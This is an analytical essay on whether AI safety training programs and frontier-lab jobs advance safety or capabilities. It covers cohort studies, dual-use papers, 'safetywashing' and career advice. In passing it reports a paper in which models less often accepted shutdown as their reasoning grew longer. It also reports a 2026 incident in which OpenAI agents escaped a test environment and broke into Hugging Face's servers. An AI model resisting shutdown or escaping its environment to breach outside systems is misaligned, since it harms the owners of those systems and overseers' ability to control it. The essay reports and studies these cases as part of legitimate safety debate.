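However, the score cutoff at 600 would be a poor place to run the study. Only one in five people who reached the final stage got an offer, so most people on both sides of the cutoff never attended. The cutoff also didn't fully determine who advanced. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants to the empirical research track reached the final stage, compared with 58% of the second-highest fifth. A better test for MATS would compare, within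 each mentor's ranking, the last people to receive offers with the first people on the waiting list.

### Objections to the study

Small numbers are the most serious practical problem. Thomas-Walters gives typical cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, and only some of those people will be near a cutoff. Few alumni take capabilities jobs, which makes the problem worse. In version A of the example, a simple comparison of 100 admitted and 100 rejected applicants would give a 95% confidence interval from one fewer capabilities worker per hundred to 13 more. Researchers would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 10%, and more for a full regression discontinuity analysis.

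Thomas-Walters proposes pooling applicants from many programs, which loses some information about each one. Even a pooled study might find no clear effect, and readers could mistake that for proof that the programs do nothing. A commenter on the audit pointed out that showing a program has no meaningful effect requires a different statistical test.

Another objection is that most of a program's impact may come from people well above the cutoff. Someone who works with ML4Good wrote that its bootcamps mostly exist for the best three participants, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. MATS likewise thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows in a cohort account for most of the impact. A comparison at the cutoff would leave these people out. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a program, so the difference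 it makes could be greatest near the cutoff. That is reasonable but untested, and helping an exceptional researcher a little might still be worth more than helping an average one a lot. The top participants may also account for most of the harm, since the strongest graduates are presumably the ones capabilities teams most want to hire. Thomas-Walters concedes that the study would be more useful for deciding whether funders should pay for 70 places instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

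MATS raised two further objections, mainly to a commenter's suggestion that it admit one cohort partly by lottery. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and it can't make them accept anyone. It also believes very capable AI may be only a few years away, so "every MATS cohort counts", yet its most important results take six to 18 months to appear. These are strong reasons against a lottery but weak ones against a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect mentors' choices and could start with cohorts whose results have already appeared.

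Whether the programs do harm is in dispute, but one commenter saw no need to measure their effects, arguing that even people who doubted the programs worked would have to accept that they "certainly aren't hurting anyone". Another commenter, who favored a trial, noted that it might show fewer participants entering capabilities work. It could also show more, so a program might be tempted to analyze the results privately and publish them only if they looked good. Publishing the definitions and planned analysis in advance would make this harder, as would having someone classify each job without knowing whether the person had attended.

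The comparison would still show only what a place at MATS adds to the alternatives, because some rejected applicants will attend another program. Closing every program might have a larger effect. Eighteen months is also too short to distinguish people who would never have entered the field from people who would have entered it later. Following both groups for three to five years, as one commenter suggested, would show whether the rejected applicants catch up.

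### Would someone else have filled the job?

Even a perfect study of the cutoff wouldn't answer the second question, and it could make a program look better than it is. Suppose a study follows 200 applicants, half of them admitted, and there are 100 safety jobs for them. If the program helps its alumni win 60 of those jobs, the rejected applicants get the other 40. The study would show a 20-point gain from attending, yet 100 people would have safety jobs with or without the program. The same could happen with a fixed number of capabilities jobs.

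How far this applies to safety depends on whether its employers are short of people or of positions. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. If employers would rather leave a position empty than lower their standards, a graduate who meets those standards adds to the field, while one who falls slightly short joins many similar applicants. According to Weronika Żurek's 2026 review of talent needs, which Thomas-Walters cites, the field is short of senior researchers who can mentor others, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who can build new programs. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programs train researchers, while advocacy and running organizations draw on a much smaller pool. On that evidence, an additional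 junior researcher is fairly likely to take a job that someone similar would have filled.

None of the 17 programs had published anything on this question. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if their chosen candidate had not applied. Managers of capabilities teams could answer the same questions about the program graduates they hire.

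## Does safety research at a frontier lab also advance capabilities?

Every count of alumni working in safety depends on which jobs the counter classifies as safety jobs. This is usually easy to decide for a nonprofit that tests models for deception, but harder for a frontier lab, which can use a safety team's methods directly in its next product. If much of that research also makes models more capable, some of the alumni whom the programs count as safety workers have a mixed effect.

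### RLHF, the standard example

RLHF, or training on human preferences, is the usual example of safety research that improved products. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has called it a "basic solution" that would make harder alignment problems easier to work on. But when OpenAI published InstructGPT, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks".

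In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by the decision to work on RLHF. Christiano argued that companies could have got most of the commercial benefit in other ways, such as by training models to imitate good answers, and that others would increasingly have had reason to develop RLHF themselves. Christiano also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, since there are few of them and they aren't trying to advance capabilities.

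Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* tried to estimate the harm. One guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. A defender of the work replied that $10 billion was only 2–5% of the commenter's own estimate of total AI investment in 2023, $200–500 billion, and would bring very general AI forward by perhaps one or two weeks. The commenter answered that the money that followed ChatGPT went more directly toward general AI than most AI spending did, and so might do three to five times as much harm per dollar, which would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks.

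These are guesses from the months after ChatGPT's release, before anyone knew how much investment would follow. They also depend on what companies would have used instead of RLHF. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been built without RLHF, and judged it commercially unviable. If that is right, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, at least at the time.

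### A paper about reasoning for too long

In August 2025, a week before applications closed for the Anthropic Fellows Program, an Anthropic researcher urged more people to apply and praised the quality of the fellows' research. A critic replied that two papers from the latest round were not about AI safety, and advised applicants to avoid ending up on similar projects.

One of the two was about reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and generally do better when they write more. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where these models do worse when they write more. Six of the researchers were Anthropic fellows.

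Standard arithmetic tests didn't show the effect, so the researchers built tasks that might. In one, a model is told it has an apple and an orange, then given some irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and then asked how many fruits it has, which is always two. With irrelevant mathematics in the question, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions when it chose how long to reason.

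Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Giving it examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this. In a separate task with logic puzzles, the longest answers often came from models that kept doubting their own deductions.

For the paper's section on alignment, the researchers gave the models 15 sets of questions about behavior that might matter for the safety of advanced AI, including whether they would mind being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted being switched off 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed.

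The critic was right that most of the paper is not directly about safety. Even the alignment result is modest. Gema and colleagues focused on the shutdown questions because those showed clear trends, while most of the others were flat or noisy. With 15 sets of questions and several models, a clear trend somewhere is less surprising than in a single test. Claude's answers also often included speculation about whether its preference for survival was real or simulated.

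But a paper can fall outside safety without being capabilities work. This one mostly documents failures, and it recommends testing models' safety at many lengths of reasoning because a short test could miss a problem. A lab could use the findings to build a better reasoner, as it could with almost any report of a fault. A defender of the program added that research on inverse scaling, where more computing makes a model worse at a task, had begun years earlier at FAR AI, a safety organization. That history explains why a safety mentor would propose the project, but not how the results could be used.

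### A paper about training without human labels

The critic's case against the other paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), is stronger. Companies usually need people to label answers as good or bad before they can train a model to prefer the good ones. The paper describes a way for a model to produce the labels itself.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set D a score:

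U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and may keep it if the score falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

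Training models on their own labels worked about as well as training them on correct labels. Accuracy at judging solutions to mathematics problems was 77.0% with the models' own labels and 78.1% with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, it was 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, the models' own labels led to higher accuracy than crowdsourced human labels, 68.0% compared with 65.5%.

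Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored the assistant's answers, and its average score matched that of an assistant trained with the company's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. It also learned about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

The critic called this some of the most capability-improving research anyone could do, because labs now put so much effort into reinforcement learning and the method supplies a training signal for tasks that have no labels. The critic also rejected the paper's claim to be relevant to safety, arguing that TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model knows the right answer, not whether it is honest. Alpaca, in the critic's view, is a poor test of harmlessness because it consists largely of innocent requests, such as designing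 a sudoku puzzle.

The paper supports much of this. Wen and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as a test of common misconceptions, call all three benchmarks popular measures of capabilities, and say the method can improve the training of frontier models. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) also groups it with methods that let language models become more accurate without outside supervision. But that group includes debate, in which models argue for opposing answers and which safety researchers have long studied as a way to supervise AI. So a method's place in the group doesn't determine whether it is safety work.

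The best argument for the paper is that it might help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model on tasks too hard for people to judge. If people label such tasks badly, a model may learn to exploit their mistakes. A model that labels the tasks itself might avoid this. The critic objected that oversight has to pass on the right values, and many different sets of values are coherent.

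An example in the paper illustrates the objection. The model has to label the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each. The labels are consistent whether they favor honesty and correct code or lying and cheating, so the method chooses between the two sets only by how natural each is to the model. This works if the model's strongest concept of harmlessness is the one people want. A commenter who thought the oversight argument fairly plausible called this one of its "sketchy" steps.

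The method also can't teach a model a preference that it has no way of guessing. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the model's labels were no better than chance. For alignment, they propose that people write the principles, use the method to label which answers follow them, and check that the model has understood them. This would leave humans in charge of the values, but the paper doesn't test the proposal.

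On this evidence the paper is dual-use, and its benefit to capabilities is better established than its benefit to safety. The experiments show that a lab can train a good assistant with fewer human labels, but not that the method would keep a model honest on tasks nobody can check.

### Is one project in six acceptable?

A defender of the program accepted for the sake of argument that about one project in six had ended up outside safety and that another was dual-use. They thought this was a good ratio. A few research projects produce most of the value, they argued, so a program has to try many things, and some will turn into something else. Fellows who spent months looking for a safety result and found something else would still need something to show for their time. Refusing to publish would also withhold any safety findings in the paper.

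The defender also estimated that capabilities research gets about 30 times as much investment as safety research. If so, a project big enough to add 1% to safety research would add only about 0.03% to capabilities research. The defender would have felt differently during a ten-year pause on AI development.

This is reassuring about an average project but less so about an exceptional one, because a few projects produce most of the progress in capabilities research too. A program that expects a few of its projects to matter a great deal for safety can't assume that its accidental contributions to capabilities will all be average. RLHF, for example, came from a small group of researchers, and the dispute over its effects involves billions of dollars.

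The one-in-six figure is also very uncertain, since it comes from a single round with six papers. A former MATS participant recalled several projects there that were "just capabilities", though surely less than a sixth of the total, and wanted MATS to analyze its own output. They doubted that counting papers was the right method, since one influential paper can matter more than dozens of others.

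The critic replied mainly that a program that calls itself safety training should tell applicants that some projects are not safety work, even if the ratio is fine. Otherwise a fellow who moved across the world to work on safety might have to choose between doing a project they object to and quarreling with their mentor. One defender of the papers admitted that they wouldn't expect a junior person who wants a job to stand up to a senior researcher.

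Anthropic has since answered part of this complaint. It originally announced the program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time on safety research. It now openly advertises capabilities-focused projects and plans to separate the applications. Anthropic supports fellows on those projects directly, while Constellation, its recruiting partner, supports those working on safety and security. Anthropic also says that mentors pitch their ideas and fellows choose among them, which gives fellows some chance to avoid projects they dislike.

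Separate tracks wouldn't have resolved the 2025 dispute, though, because both papers could have come out of a safety track. To know what they were signing up for, applicants would need to see the finished projects of earlier fellows on the same track, including the ones that drifted toward capabilities.

### The quarrel over "safetywashing"

The critic then suggested that presenting capabilities research as safety research was a central example of safetywashing. The word comes from "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. The defender who had accepted the one-in-six ratio replied that safetywashing meant safety-themed work done for publicity by people who mostly didn't care about the risk. The defender argued that the word didn't apply because the mentors did care, and that "accidental safetywashing" made no more sense than "accidental first-degree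 murder". Another commenter disagreed, arguing that most greenwashing involves no conscious plan to deceive, so safetywashing needn't either.

The defender attributed a narrower sense of the word to Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher. In that sense, a benchmark is safetywashed if people advertise it as a safety test but its scores mostly track general capability. The defender gave TruthfulQA as an example, but added that not every paper that uses it is safetywashing.

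Someone who knew several of the researchers asked why people couldn't just call the papers bad safety research. They saw "safetywashing" as a personal attack on the researchers' motives, and they thought both papers were probably good for safety anyway. The commenter who had compared safetywashing with greenwashing replied that if a tobacco company employed "safety researchers" to work on cigarette safety, everyone would be suspicious of their results. The commenter argued that because AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, people should be free to ask whether money is shaping their safety research without first meeting an unusually high standard of proof.

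The researchers' acquaintance thought the tobacco analogy failed because many supervisors at AI labs had spent years worrying about AI, whereas tobacco scientists had not usually spent years in a community worried about cigarettes before joining a company. If people with that background published something harmful, the acquaintance thought the simplest explanation was that they were mistaken, perhaps because their surroundings had distorted their views. If they were knowingly misleading the public, some colleagues would surely have resigned and spoken out.

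The commenter replied that most fellows have not spent years in the safety community, and that good intentions at the start of a career offer little protection. The commenter knew people who had worked closely with Anthropic, and thought these people would call its research safetywashing. They kept quiet partly because of nondisclosure agreements, which, according to the commenter, Anthropic had said it didn't plan to enforce. The commenter used "safetywashing" to mean research so skewed by a company's incentives that its mistakes tend to favor the company, and wasn't alleging a conscious plan.

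By this point the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Both accepted that a sincere researcher could absorb a bias from an employer, and they differed over whether to call that being wrong or safetywashing. An advantage of the commenter's definition is that outsiders can partly check whether it applies without knowing anyone's motives, by looking at whether a lab's questionable safety papers consistently help its business. The two disputed papers give mixed evidence. One offers a cheaper way to train assistants, which is plainly good for Anthropic, while the other reports that Anthropic's own models get distracted, and sound more attached to survival, the longer they think, which is not. Two papers are far too few to establish a pattern, but someone could check all of a lab's safety research the same way.

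Self-selection among applicants could also introduce bias. One person considering the program decided that their most practical ideas would probably advance capabilities more than alignment, and leaned toward not pursuing them. If others with the same worry don't apply, the remaining applicants will be people who see less danger in dual-use work or haven't thought about it.

### A blurred line, according to MATS

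Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, said that "all safety work is capabilities work" in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026. People often compare capabilities research to a plane's engine and safety research to its steering. Kidd objected that once a plane reliably lands where passengers want to go, more of them get on, and then they want a faster engine. Kidd could imagine avoiding this only if a completely trusted team with enormous resources worked in secret until the final system was ready.

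Kidd was "50-50" on whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily. Kidd thought that someone else would have developed it before long, and that a delay of a year or two would have gained little because so few people were working on safety before ChatGPT. The field grew with the public attention that followed, and larger models made new kinds of safety research possible. This is a reasonable argument if the field needed ChatGPT to grow. But MATS started about a year before ChatGPT, so some growth was already under way, and a delay might have gained more than Kidd thought.

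Kidd has an interest in this view, since it makes dual-use work by MATS alumni look unavoidable. The view also makes MATS's placement figures harder to interpret. If all safety work advances capabilities to some degree, the fact that 80% of alumni work in safety doesn't show how much they contribute to safety and how much to capabilities.

### Three ways to classify a lab job

The simplest method is to classify people by team, counting everyone on a safety team as safety and everyone else in a technical role as capabilities. Christopher Clay's 4.5% estimate came close to this, since it covered people at frontier labs who weren't explicitly on safety teams. Outsiders can often check someone's team, but team names can mislead in both directions. For example, a fellow in Anthropic's reinforcement learning track may be building practice tasks for safety.

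Classifying work by stated aim means asking people what their work is for. The 2024 MATS survey took roughly this approach, letting alumni choose their own categories. This method can identify safety work on a product team, but it relies on people's judgment of their own motives, which the safetywashing argument gives reason to doubt.

Classifying work by its likely effect means predicting what it will change. This method comes closest to what critics care about, but it is by far the hardest to use. The table applies all three methods to some of the cases described so far.

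| Work at a frontier lab | By team | By stated aim | By likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing where longer reasoning fails | Safety | Safety | Small for both |
| Training models on their own labels | Safety | Safety | Both, with capabilities clearer |
| Building practice tasks for safety on a reinforcement learning team | Capabilities | Safety | Depends on the tasks |
| "Alignment and pretraining" | Unclear | Both | Both |
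| Pretraining, by someone who hopes to make the lab safer | Capabilities | Safety | Capabilities, unless they influence the lab |

The choice could change the alumni counts a lot. In a hypothetical group of 100 alumni, 80 work in safety, including 40 on safety teams at frontier labs, and 10 work in capabilities. Counting by team gives eight safety workers for every capabilities worker. If one in six of the 40 were really doing capabilities work, about seven people would move to the capabilities count, and the ratio would fall to 73 to 17, or roughly four to one. If one in three were, as a strict reader of the two disputed papers might assume, the ratio would be about three to one.

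The figure of 40 is invented, and a share of papers from one round of one program is a poor guide to whole careers. Counting alumni by stated aim would probably push the ratio the other way, because some people on capabilities teams would say they were there for safety. Programs could publish the number of alumni on each team, which others can verify. They could also ask outside reviewers to judge the likely effect of a random sample of research published by alumni at labs. The reviewers would still miss unpublished methods, which may be the ones that help products most.

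## Is working at a frontier lab good for safety?

People at a lab can affect safety in ways that don't appear in research papers. Someone on a pretraining team might argue for caution in meetings, gain experience that a safety organization later needs, or warn the public about something only insiders can see. Some alumni in capabilities jobs are doing more good than harm if these benefits are large. But if the benefits are small and safety jobs at labs also have downsides, placement figures overstate the programs' success.

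The best-known advice on the question is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review last revised substantially in August 2024. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work if one of its primary effects is to speed up progress toward transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the whole of society) while nobody knows how to build it safely. The rule has exceptions, for work that probably reduces risk more than it adds. The advice therefore depends on the job:

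| Kind of job | Examples | Advice since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Alignment research, rules for releasing models safely, protecting models from theft | Some of these are probably among the most valuable jobs available, for people who fit them |
| Capabilities | Training larger models, improving their design or hardware | Steer clear, unless you trust the company's leadership a great deal |
| Product and business | Marketing, sales, fundraising, operations | The same |

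According to the review, fine-tuning finished models and building applications probably speed up transformative AI less than training bigger models does. This was more accurate in 2024 than it is now, because labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining. A graduate who joins a reinforcement learning team today may be working on one of the main sources of progress.

The original version was milder. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. In February 2024 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, complained that the 80,000 Hours job board advertised engineering and support jobs with little connection to safety at these labs. 80,000 Hours removed one listing but replied that even a non-safety role at a lab could be the best career step for some readers. The revision six months later was more cautious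 about such roles and cited several recent events at OpenAI as reasons for concern.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026, Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, still called the question complicated. He traced much of the disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and alignment research nearly hopeless, see an indefinite pause in AI development as the only solution, and a lab job doesn't help bring one about. People who think AI is coming anyway, and that humanity will probably get through, are much keener on lab jobs.

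One critic, whom several software engineers had asked for advice, always advises against working at a frontier lab, even in a safety job. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can be expected to do more harm than good.

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, in 2023 or earlier. On a rough reading, four leaned in favor under at least some conditions, four leaned against, and three thought it depended on the work. 80,000 Hours had picked people it knew disagreed, so their reasons are more useful than the even split, which doesn't show how common each view is among experts.

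### Access to models and computing power

The usual argument for doing safety work at a lab is that the research will be better. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators as advantages. Todd added that researchers inside a lab can see a method through to the finished product, where it has to work to help anyone. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that troubling behavior such as deception can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, so alignment researchers benefit from seeing new models early. He thought early access mattered less for interpretability, because researchers still don't understand the models anyone can download.

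Good safety work also happens outside the labs. Todd's example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped pioneer AI control and has studied deceptive models with Anthropic. A graduate who can get the necessary access through such a partnership has less need for a lab job.

Ellen argues that access can't help because safety researchers are trying to do something impossible. In Ellen's view, as engineers scale models up and connect them to more of the outside world, the number of possible interactions grows too fast for any general containment method to keep up. Ellen gives little argument for this in the post itself, and most alignment researchers are in effect betting that it is false. A more practical objection is that research into dangerous capabilities may give colleagues ideas for building them. Published research could do this too, but colleagues inside the lab hear about the work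 first and have the computing power to act on it.

*Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning*, a reply to the critic who always says no, argues that if the labs are not on track to solve alignment, they need more people who know how to work on it, since whoever builds very general AI will have to align it. The critic doubts that one more researcher would change the odds much, and expects the lab to use any finding that helps capabilities. The reply also concedes that joining OpenAI to do alignment research looked like a lost cause, though Anthropic at least seemed to be trying.

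The argument from access mostly fails for capabilities and product staff. An engineer on a pretraining team may have more computing power than anyone in safety, but has to use it for pretraining. One of the survey's respondents thought people in such jobs could often shift their work toward safety projects. Managers can also shift work away from safety. Ellen warns that they may order a safety researcher to do product work, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks.

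### Career capital

Career capital is the skills, knowledge, connections and credentials that help someone do more good later. 80,000 Hours believes that a frontier lab is among the best places for many people to build career capital, and that early in a career, building it can matter more than the direct effect of the work.

Some of the experts applied this even to capabilities jobs. One thought a junior employee's gain in skill would probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities would do harm. Another compared one additional capabilities researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. That comparison may understate the harm, because a typical conference author has far less effect on frontier AI than a member of a pretraining team. A third thought a small number of top researchers and engineers account for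 much of the field's progress. A fourth advised against work on the main bottlenecks, such as making the training of large models more efficient, even when it would help a person's career.

The critic who always says no once accepted the argument that lab jobs build career capital, but came to think that anyone a frontier lab would hire for machine-learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere. The critic also considers labs poor places to learn because turnover is high and there is little mentoring. The hiring bar is high, and some MATS fellows have tried to join labs and failed. But a credential can be valuable even if its holder learns little. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, former lab employees generally raise money for startups easily, and a wide range of people respect their opinions. Their standing could fall if AI caused a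 serious disaster, and governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone who still holds equity in a lab.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page partly for people who work at frontier companies, gives two former OpenAI employees as examples of what such experience can lead to. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Both had worked on governance or policy at OpenAI, so their careers are weak evidence about the value of a capabilities job. Both also had to leave the company to do these things. Anyone who joins a capabilities team for the experience also needs to leave at some point, and one expert warned of people who keep getting promoted and never get around to safety.

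The argument is even weaker for product jobs, because people can practice building applications at the many companies that use AI without advancing the frontier. The expert who was encouraging about junior technical roles made an exception for fundraising and publicity, which can do a lot for a lab's capabilities but teach few skills that transfer to safety projects.

### Influence on culture and policy

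Lab employees can raise safety concerns with colleagues, and 80,000 Hours suggests that those who do may become part of the company's "conscience". It adds that this probably shouldn't be a major reason to take a job. One expert it surveyed would support taking a capabilities role to lobby for safety only if the role was very senior.

In the discussion of Ellen's post, a commenter reasonably argued that a worried capabilities researcher may have more influence than someone on the safety team. Colleagues expect safety researchers to talk about danger and can discount it, but they may take more notice of an engineer who is helping to build the model. However, another of the experts thought that criticism carries far more weight from a high performer, and that employees should spend at least 95% of their time at work on doing their job well. On a capabilities team, doing the job well means making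 AI more powerful, so the people with the most influence will generally have contributed the most to that.

The critic who always answers no argues that to steer a lab, an employee would have to win an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its commercial interests and survive the backlash. A common reply is that a few people could achieve something much more modest. This idea, known as "ten people on the inside", is that even a reckless company might have a handful of staff who care about the risk and can take the easiest precautions. Todd thought the first few precautions might make the company much safer even if it still did far too little. But Todd also told The Cognitive Revolution that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years, so this role suits only very unusual people.

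There is some evidence that employees can influence a lab from within. 80,000 Hours reports that current OpenAI employees raised concerns, publicly and privately, about the company's political activities, and that OpenAI responded with "meaningful clarifications and commitments". 80,000 Hours doesn't describe the commitments, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

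OpenAI is a harder test, because its safety staff once had senior leaders and a public promise of resources. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, about 20 people who worked on how to control AI systems smarter than humans, but reportedly never gave the team that much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng, a safety lead, left in November.

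If people this senior couldn't secure computing power that their employer had promised, a recent graduate of a training program is unlikely to do better. But these cases may make inside influence look weaker than it is, because people who resign in frustration often explain why in public, while someone who talks a company out of a bad decision may not be free to mention it. The team's existence and the promise of computing power also suggest that its members had some influence for a time.

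Staff can have a lot of influence as a group. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. The staff were able to overrule the directors, but they wanted to keep the chief executive. A few more employees worried about safety would have made little difference unless they had persuaded many others.

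Some of the clearest effects on safety policy came from people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. According to *OpenAI exodus*, Kokotajlo gave up shares worth 85% of the family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticize the company. After a public outcry that May, OpenAI stopped using financial pressure to get such signatures. Three years earlier, seven employees had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly over differences about safety. Anthropic's policy of tying stronger models to stronger safeguards seems to have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. But the seven also created another competitor in the race to build more powerful AI, which Ellen and others object to.

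### Raising the alarm

Lab employees could also warn people outside the labs about risks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks after other channels have failed. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* quotes the letter's argument that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the letter also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism.

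This could be an argument for capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs. The commenter who thought engineers more persuasive also thought engineers might see developments that the company keeps from its safety team. The critic who always says no expects companies to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, whatever their team. The critic adds that a whistleblower can usually act only once, because even an employer that can't fire them will move them away from anything important. That gives them a reason to wait for better evidence, perhaps until it is too late. Evidence that looks damning to an expert may also fail to persuade politicians or the public.

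In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

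The two sides give very different accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said all three researchers had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. After the three published a letter about being dismissed, OpenAI said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

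Korbak said OpenAI gave a reason only verbally, citing how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted the access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed a request to remove it. Balesni believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In the letter, the three denied leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access, and they said colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

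Outsiders can't tell which account is right while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. Either way, safety staff were doing useful work that needed an insider, since outside investigators depend on employees who can explain the company's systems. OpenAI could also remove those employees abruptly without saying publicly what they had done. Even if its reasons were good, keeping them vague leaves other staff unsure what they may safely discuss with an auditor. None of the three claims to have been a whistleblower in the usual sense, so people who did intend to speak out without permission would presumably run a greater risk.

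### Helping a more careful company lead

Some people believe that one lab is more responsible than its rivals and that the world will be safer if it stays ahead. A leading company can set standards that others copy, test the most advanced models for danger, and speak to governments with authority. This argument could justify almost any job at the right company, including sales, because commercial success would help it stay ahead. Todd didn't want to rule the argument out. 80,000 Hours accepts the logic but notes that all the leading labs face the same pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, which makes them behave more alike.

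Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) explains one such decision in unusual detail. After about seven years studying AI risk at the foundation, Carlsmith was moving to Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, mainly because it seemed unusually likely to do things that only a leading lab can do, such as sharing evidence of danger or supporting the right regulation. A world without Anthropic seemed worse to Carlsmith, though this depends on what its staff would be doing instead.

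Carlsmith also argued that a good person could rightly work for a harmful company. As a first approximation, each employee adds to whatever the company does, for better or worse. But the good done by someone's own work may outweigh any harm they add this way, and Carlsmith knew safety researchers at other institutions who seemed to be examples. This argument supports safety jobs much better than product jobs. A salesperson mostly contributes to the company's overall success, so if that success is harmful, the job probably is too.

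In the essay, Carlsmith puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. One commenter found it incredible that someone could write this and still take the job. Another thought Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. Their disagreement depends largely on what other companies will do. Carlsmith thinks the only good reason to try to build superintelligence is that someone else may do it anyway, and doubts that Anthropic should shut down alone.

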